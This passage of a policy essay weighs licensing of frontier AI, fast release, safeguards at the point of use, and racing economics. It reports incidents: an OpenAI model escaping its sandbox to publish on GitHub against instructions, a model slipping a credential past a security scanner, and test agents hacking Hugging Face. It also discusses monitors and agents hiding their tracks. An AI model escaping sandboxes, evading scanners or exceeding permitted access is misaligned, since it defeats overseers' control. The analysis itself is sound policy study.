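Critics can fairly object that the government has too few people who could examine a frontier model. Most specialists work for developers, and examiners who need a company's tools and explanations to understand its model are not very independent. Approval by such examiners could be worse than none, because hospitals would trust it and relax their own precautions. CISA's loss of a third of its staff shows how quickly a government can lose the expertise it has.

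The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have technical staff and secure facilities, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Using them would take extra time and money, and the proposal concerns cyber benchmarks, which are easier to assess than misalignment. Still, the British institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra show that government testers can discover serious misbehaviour in a leading model. Experts are scarce, so it makes sense to begin with a handful of developers, but those developers should still be checked.

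### Political misuse

Critics of licensing can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a recent example of what officials might do with more power. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. Another senior official publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar".

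On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded it had to shut both models down for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 30 June. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary about it. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The legal basis was also doubtful, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server does not take any software out of the country.

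The objection is serious because a licensing law would remove the legal doubt. An official with a grudge could hold up a company's next model by citing classified test results, leaving the company almost no grounds for appeal. Developers would learn to avoid offending the government, even when it wanted to use their models in ways they thought dangerous.

Rasser draws the opposite lesson. He argues that even a valid security concern needed a trusted process to evaluate it, though he does not claim that the June order was retaliation. He wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and protections against industry capture, because without one the government acts on private claims that nobody has verified. *Who Can Say No?* suggests rules for such a body. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. Companies would have a fast right of appeal,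 and the supervisor would have to record even its decisions not to act, so that it could not quietly let a favoured company through.

These rules would have helped in June, but they don't fully answer the objection. Congress could create a careful new agency and still leave the president with the export controls and supply chain labels he already has. The SAFE AI Act would also let the commerce secretary, who sent Anthropic the June letter, block a model. The NRC has five commissioners with fixed terms, which gives it more distance from the White House, although the president dismissed one of them in 2025. The Anthropic case is therefore a strong argument against giving this power to a cabinet secretary, but a weaker one against having an approval body.

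### Incumbents and developers abroad

Licensing could also protect large developers from competition. A safety case costs a large developer a small part of its revenue but might use up a new rival's first round of funding. Developers that publish their weights would have a particular problem, because they can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system, recognises both the burden on small developers and the danger that incumbents will capture the regulator. Its remedies include lighter duties for less important systems and cooling-off periods before officials can move into industry.

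The November framework would send examiners only to companies developing the most advanced models, which spares most start-ups. But a challenger would still bear the full cost of examination just as it caught up with the leaders. Overlapping state and federal rules could add to that cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed AI framework, accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. But none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

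Developers abroad would not need American approval to train a model. *After Mythos*, a set of national security recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. A 30-day review would use up about an eighth of that lead if it delayed all of a developer's work. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the developer could keep training its next model during the review. A review as long as a nuclear reactor's would use up the whole lead. Extending approval to internal use would also slow research directly, so the form of approval that best fits the summer's accidents would reduce the US lead over China the most.

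The benefit of American approval depends on the danger. If criminals want to use a model to attack a water company, approval only delays them until a foreign model with similar abilities is available for download. But approval reduces the risk that an American developer's own agents will escape from its computers, whatever China does.

Other countries may also regulate AI. Rasser proposes that allies recognise each other's reviews. In September 2026, the Chinese national standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which makes AI development the first priority but also includes principles for grading risks and preventing loss of control. The framework is guidance and falls well short of a shared approval system, but it suggests that there is already some basis for a common hazard scale.

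## The case for fast release, with safeguards where AI is used

Outside approval takes time, and some people think the delay is more dangerous than the models. Developers who release models in stages say they learn about faults from real use, and military planners say rivals won't wait. Other opponents of approval care less about speed. They think a model's danger depends mostly on what people connect it to, so the rules should cover a hospital's use of a coding agent rather than the model itself. Someone can hold either view without the other; for example, a general may want every new model within a month but have no interest in rules for hospitals.

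### What developers learn from use

OpenAI has made the fullest case for gradual release. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected AGI to arrive in one jump, which made it sensible to treat weak systems with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

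Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose the hospital's agent makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 jobs. A developer who runs 1,000 test jobs has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. If customers give the agent a million jobs a day, it will make the mistake about 100 times daily. But if a few closely watched hospitals ran 10,000 jobs a day between them, there would be a 95 percent chance of the mistake occurring within three days, with far fewer patients at risk. So this is a better case for releasing in stages than for releasing quickly to everyone. Either kind of release exposes the mistake only if somebody notices it, and swapped allergies could go unnoticed for months.

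OpenAI's best example comes from its own *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for long periods that staff tried out internally under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the outside network, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned such failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

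This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned all of it without outside customers. The company also couldn't undo everything the model had done. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other researchers had already copied the technique, a harmless way to train a small model faster, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Leaked patient records would have been just as hard to recall.

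Gradual release also depends on someone deciding when the evidence is bad enough to stop. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety*, 2025). OpenAI does accept some limits. The statement allows for releasing a risky model only to trusted users, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when developers will have to solve serious safety problems before going further. But OpenAI sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, so Jackson's objection still applies.

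### Defenders and rivals

Delay can also do harm. If a model finds flaws in hospital software, the hospital wants to hear about them before an attacker does. Altman wants developers to use new models quickly to secure critical infrastructure. In May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave a historical argument for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Criminals can download these tools for free, but defenders have gained more from them because they have deeper access to their own systems.

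Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the history was painful at times, such as when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. A hospital that can't patch its software gains little from learning about the software's flaws early, especially if attackers learn about them on the same day. Giving defenders a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps most of the benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could also give defenders more time.

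The Pentagon argues for speed because of rivals. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum calls for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and directs commanders to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification.

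Military use of AI has grown quickly. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reported in August that GenAI.mil, the military's main AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. One Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. The Navy has since also ranked slow adoption as the bigger risk.

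The memorandum doesn't estimate either risk. A month's delay could lead to deaths in a war where both sides change tactics every week, but it matters much less for office paperwork, and the 30-day target covers both. An unreliable model can also slow an army down, for instance by corrupting its supply records. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, since the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact". But funding will depend partly on how much people use a system, which gives programme managers little reason to report that soldiers should use it less.

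### Rules for uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of putting safeguards where people use AI. They set out their position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper explicitly excludes military AI, so it gives the Pentagon no support. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats "normal technology" as one of two schools of thought about AI. According to this school, society has time to adapt and conventional public policy should work.

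Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can limit how much power a system gets. Even if the hospital's agent is brilliant at programming, it can't change a drug dose without write access to the patient database. Many people who worry about losing control of AI instead expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on aligning those systems.

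Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure for safeguards, because error-prone agents make little business sense, and they want regulators in each sector to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. The example is encouraging, but car crashes are public and a regulator could revoke the licence, whereas a hospital can't easily tell which of two coding agents hides more mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to social media as an industry where things turned out differently.

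Their 2026 essay adds a reason to doubt that controls on models would last. Nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they think restrictions would gain a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict downloadable models too, and perhaps license every release. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which means making hospitals, water companies and other likely victims better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. They admit that governments have done far too little of this.

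Regulating AI by use requires deciding which uses to cover. Mittelsteadt, writing in early 2024 for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, shows how hard that is. A Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was meant to cover only AI with a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. He thinks it would still have covered driverless ride-hailing cars and the software that balances loads in data centres. Companies that can't tell whether a rule covers them may also delay useful projects. He cites a report that 44 percent of large companies had briefly paused decisions on deploying AI because of uncertainty about regulation.

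He wants Congress to define a much shorter list of systemically important assets, an idea that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body Congress created, proposed in 2020. He doesn't trust CISA to keep such a list short by itself. A short list would direct inspectors to a large regional hospital before a small clinic, which is sensible when organisations fail one at a time. It works less well when thousands of clinics depend on the same model, because they could all fail at once even though none would be important enough for the list. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, and it is a good reason to keep some rules for the model's supplier even if most rules cover its users.

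### What the safeguards consist of

Thapa and colleagues aim for what they call operational trustworthiness, meaning that people should be able to limit what an AI system does, see what it is doing, reconstruct what it did and recover from its mistakes. This has to hold both on ordinary days and in emergencies, when instruments are failing and information is missing.

| Safeguard | At the hospital | How it can fail |
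|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | The agent can change a test copy of the software but can't open patient records | Staff widen its permissions to finish an urgent job |
| Reversible actions | The system keeps the old version of everything the agent changes | Restoring a record doesn't undo a dose that a patient has already had |
| Human fallback | Nurses practise working from paper charts | The people who know the old procedure leave |
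| Logs | The system records what the agent reads and changes, in a file the agent can't edit | Nobody reads the file, or staff use a different AI tool |
| A plan for losing the supplier | Programmers can take over, or the hospital has tested another model | The other model has the same flaw |

Thapa and colleagues would judge a system partly by how long it takes to contain a problem after detecting it. Suppose a hospital's faulty AI agent changes 20 patient records a minute. If staff notice after three hours and take another half hour to stop it, they have 4,200 records to check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. A breaker that tripped after 100 changes would leave staff with only 100 records to check, however slowly they reacted, but the hospital would have to accept that it would sometimes interrupt a legitimate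 job.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or that a faster and less careful product would win the market. They prefer monitoring, with a person brought in when something looks wrong. An incident with OpenAI's long-running model suggests another reason for scepticism. The model got a credential past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, so a person approving them one by one might have missed their combined effect.

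A plan for losing their AI supplier is the safeguard that hospitals and other users may be most likely to forget, because suppliers rarely disappear. But the public lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, and customers could not have prevented it. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. If a grid operator relies on AI to restore power after a blackout, the blackout might also take down the AI.

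### Whether the safeguards are in place

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse a decision. They want operators to act now, while the boom in AI investment can pay for the work and before changing course becomes too expensive. Anyone who justifies fast release by relying on safeguards where AI is used has to take this warning seriously, because Pendleton and colleagues specialize in those safeguards.

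Security companies agree, though they have products to sell. Lee (2026), who runs the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their operations. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, drew on roundtables with nearly 70 participants and calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

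For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators. At all but one, interviewees described widespread use of AI tools that the organisation had not approved. One interviewee estimated that 80 or 90 percent of staff used them, and some administrators with high-level access did too. Limited permissions and logs don't help when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot on a personal phone. The one operator that reported no such use had blocked unapproved tools early, so firm controls may work, or its managers may not know what staff do on their own phones. The study found that people get around controls, but it found no major incidents and no unapproved agents running safety-critical systems.

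Regulating AI by use also requires the government to know which uses are dangerous, and US agencies had barely started to work that out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 17 federal assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. None measured risk by combining the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do. Without that, an agency can't tell whether a hospital's scheduling tool deserves more attention than its coding agent. None of the agencies had fully matched precautions to risks, either. They had only 90 days for the work, and the Department of Homeland Security had given them incomplete guidance.

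The department agreed to fix the guidance, but GAO's recommendation was still open in July 2026. The administration had paused new sector assessments while it reviewed infrastructure policy, and the department expected to finish in March 2027. Two years is a long delay in AI, so rules for uses can't be assumed to be in place when a model comes out. Licensing would be no easier, since the government would need expertise for that too.

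### Harm before release

This position is hardest to defend when nobody outside the developer has used the model yet. During tests in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not given the agents any permissions that it could have limited. The incident also undermines the distinction between capability and power, since agents that are good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave them.

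Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) changed their minds about part of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote in September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

Their best reply is that a developer testing an agent is also using it, so the developer's own systems should have the same safeguards. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in controlling agents, which they expect to achieve more than the same money spent on alignment. They also call for standards for how AI companies run themselves, so that staff use the controls. They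 think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough, and they don't claim it is already a solved problem.

I find that a good reply to the claim that only alignment can prevent such accidents.

This argument is weaker when used against outside checks. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that rogue agents were found while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. But investigators are more likely to find agents that hide badly, so the known cases may be too reassuring. Someone would also have to check a developer's internal controls against the standards before a model is released, and that person would do much the same work as a resident examiner. The remaining disagreement with supporters of licensing is mostly about whether the examiner should be able to block the release.

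## Why competition can make skipping safety work profitable

Software companies sold insecure products for decades, even though buyers dislike faults. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives were at least as much to blame as bad engineering. AI could follow the same pattern, although Kapoor and Narayanan expect the market to provide much of the pressure for safeguards, because customers have little use for agents that keep making mistakes.

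### Buyers, sellers and victims

Competition can make skipping safety work profitable partly because buyers can't see how secure a product is. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. A hospital choosing between two coding agents has the same problem. If it can't tell which developer tested more thoroughly, it won't pay extra for the testing, so the careful developer has higher costs but can't charge more.

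Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson found that how well it works depends on who pays. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated products that it was going to use. Later schemes had the seller pay a commercial laboratory, so sellers looked for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer rules, and none had gone satisfactorily. The AI companies that have agreed to hire their own safety auditors could also look for lenient ones.

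Early sellers also tend to win software markets. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and its users find it expensive to switch. Anderson thought this made it perfectly rational for a company to decide "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

AI fits this description only partly. Each answer from a model uses costly computing power, and many customers can switch models quickly. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead might last. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and people may not want to give up an agent that has learned their habits.

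Victims often have no say in how much a company spends on security. Anderson gives the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

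In economics, an externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who didn't make it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a patient who gets the wrong dose months after an AI agent swapped two records may never find out that software was involved.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company can run one more safety test before releasing a model. The test would delay the release at a cost of $100 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An incident would cost the company $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion.

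The test is worth 1 percent of $3 billion to the company, or $30 million, so the company skips it. To society as a whole it is worth 1 percent of $23 billion, or $230 million, so the company should have run it. The company would run the test if its own loss from an incident reached $10 billion, because 1 percent of that is $100 million, the cost of the test. It would then bear $7 billion of the outside harm, or 35 percent, so the company doesn't have to bear all of the outside harm for its decision to change.

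Competition raises the cost of a delay, though a monopoly would also skip the test if the delay cost it $100 million. Suppose that $80 million of the $100 million is profit from customers who would sign with a rival in the meantime. Without the rival, those customers would wait, the delay would cost only $20 million, and the company would run the test for its own protection. Most of the $80 million is also not a loss to society, since the rival earns it instead.

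The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which is the main concern of people who favour fast release. If the delay cost customers more than $130 million, skipping the test would be right for society as well. Choi and colleagues find that a company without competitors would choose the best release date for society when the ratio of outside harm to the company's own liability equals the ratio of customers' benefits to the company's profit. In the example, the first ratio is 20 to 3, so customers would have to gain about $6.70 for every dollar the company earned. If they gained more, the company would be too cautious.

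### How much security a company should buy

A test is all or nothing, but a security budget can be any size. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the most profitable amount. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and let L be the company's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. If the company spends z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v). The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

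[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The first part is the loss the company avoids, and the second is what it pays. The company should keep spending until the last dollar it spends prevents just one dollar of loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that a system nobody can break into needs no spending, and that without spending the chance of a breach stays at v. Each extra dollar lowers that chance by less than the one before, and enough spending brings it close to zero. They also assume that the company cares only about its average profit, regardless of risk. They examine two families of formulas for the chance of a breach, S(z, v), which are v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α > 0 and β ≥ 1 describe how well the spending works. In both families, the best budget is never more than about 37 percent (1/e) of the expected loss vL.

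If a breach is certain without further spending and would cost a company $400,000, then with α at 0.00001 and β at 1, the best budget is $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. If three quarters of the loss falls on outsiders, the company's own loss, L, is only $100,000. The best budget is then zero, because even the first dollar spent reduces the company's expected loss by no more than a dollar. A company that bears a quarter of the harm may therefore do far less than a quarter of the safety work it would do if it bore all the harm.

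The 37 percent limit is less general than this result. Other formulas for S(z, v) allow a much larger share, and the limit fails if a company has to pay a large fixed cost before it gets any protection, as it might when building isolated networks for model weights. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, which matter most in the debate about frontier models. Because everything in their model happens at once, it leaves out any advantage from being first.

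### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that advantage in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

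A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams. If h is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if h is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety work. When µ is large, the more skilled team usually wins, so a team gains little by skipping safety work.

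Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × h, so the team gains εsh/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. That happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

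s = µ/(hn)

or complete safety if µ is at least hn. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team pays for its recklessness only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

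| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, h = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, h = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, h = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capability is harmful here because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, and a leader with a close rival cuts safety the most.

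These patterns have exceptions. If µ is 4, h is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to skip safety work. The risk can also be lower when teams know everyone's capability. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an h of 0.5, it is 42 percent, compared with 56 percent when they know only their own.

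The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. It can't show that real companies are in this position, because it assumes that a team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. It also covers only one race and one decision, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals do.

### More companies and bigger prizes

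*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the older model, more companies mean more speed and a higher risk of disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they would expect to lose from AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each company more resources can make AI safer, because the company spends some of them on safety. Taxing computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few developers.

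Two separate forces make companies hurry. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, and each improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving early. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure them separately. He asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard of catastrophe before a company accepted it. (A total hazard of 1 percent is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.) His answer is

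Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three companies and Gan's numbers, impatience contributes 0.25 percent, ignoring the danger to others adds 0.5 and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. The total is about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

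Gan applies this to the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this analysis, racing companies take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance.

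These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set κ so that companies would choose to race at that speed, so the importance of the prize is partly assumed. Its importance also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already counted all the danger from their own research, removing the contest would close only about 39 percent of the gap.

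A rule that requires more safety work could lose some of its benefit if companies respond by speeding up. Gan supposes that every company has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. In that case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but companies also move more computing power into making their models more capable, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous.

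### When danger slows the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't react when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. Both may race until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough ever to stop.

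This qualifies the older finding that information is dangerous. A company may hurry if it knows that a rival is almost as capable, but seeing that the rival has stopped can let it stop too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that even knowledge of capabilities can reduce the risk, because states may discover they are far apart and compete less.

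In a second paper from 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the two companies slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the companies may race or keep pace with safety research, and when the risk is high, only restraint is stable. A company that can hide its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

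So self-interest can slow a race, but only when the danger threatens the companies themselves. In both papers, a disaster permanently ends the companies' profits. Most of the accidents that a security-critical label is meant to prevent, such as a faulty agent harming hospital patients, would not do that. Both papers also study only two companies, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that restraint is harder in a larger group.

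Competition can even make companies too slow. Choi and colleagues consider two companies with similar technology, where releasing a product reveals whether it is safe. If private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal any problems. In their general case, companies rush when the technology is unlikely to be unsafe, wait too long when the risk is somewhat higher, and are right not to release early when it is higher still.

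Experiments with people give only limited support to any of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps for a higher payoff. Unsafe choices raised that participant's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers expected safer play when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference.

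Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers looked for that effect only after their original predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Every pair faced the same competition, and setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people take fewer risks without a rival, or more when strangers bear the harm.

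### When safety sells

Some safety work pays for itself because it makes the product better. If a hospital asks its agent to fix a failing test, an agent that repairs the software is both safer and more useful than one that deletes the patient records causing the failure. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. He cites Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke a model into deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. In Petri's tests, misalignment fell over 2025, and he reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not at xAI.

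The results show that models improved while companies were competing, but not that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart was writing in April 2026, a few months before models from several of these companies escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. His argument works best for faults that customers notice. It doesn't cover protecting model weights from thieves, which doesn't improve a model's answers. Some safeguards make a product worse to use, such as a rule that stops an agent until a person approves its next step. Anderson saw the same problem in software platforms, whose owners left out strong security because it made work harder for the programmers they wanted to attract.

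Reputation can make other safety work profitable. The loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula includes profits on future sales lost because of a breach. In the invented example, if an incident would also cost the company $7 billion in lost customers, its own loss would reach $10 billion and it would run the test even without any threat from a court. Customers will leave only if they hear about the incident, blame the right company and have a better alternative. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported similar accidents in one summer, a customer would have less reason to leave any one of them.

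Business customers are in a stronger position than the buyers in Akerlof's car market. A large hospital group can try out an agent on copies of its own systems, ask for the developer's test results and write safeguards into the contract. If proof of the extra test won the invented company more than $70 million in additional profit, this profit and the $30 million from avoided incidents would cover the cost of the delay. But Anderson noticed that managers often buy from a well-known supplier even when they know the product is poor, because nobody is likely to fire them for it.

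A careful business customer will also pay mainly for its own protection. A hospital has reason to want an agent that leaves patient records alone, but little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a criminal from using the same model against a water company. Anderson described the same gap among home computer users, who might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

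## Whether commercial pressure has reduced safety work at AI companies

Economic models can explain why a company might skip safety work when rivals are close, but they aren't evidence that any AI company has done so. The public evidence consists mostly of leaks, resignations and changes to companies' own rules. It is strongest for companies' promises, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. The evidence that companies test less is weaker, and they publish almost nothing about what they spend on safety.

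### Testing time at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Anonymous employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. GPT-4o was its first major launch under a safety framework adopted five months earlier, so inexperience may explain some of the rush. Competition may also have played a part, since OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

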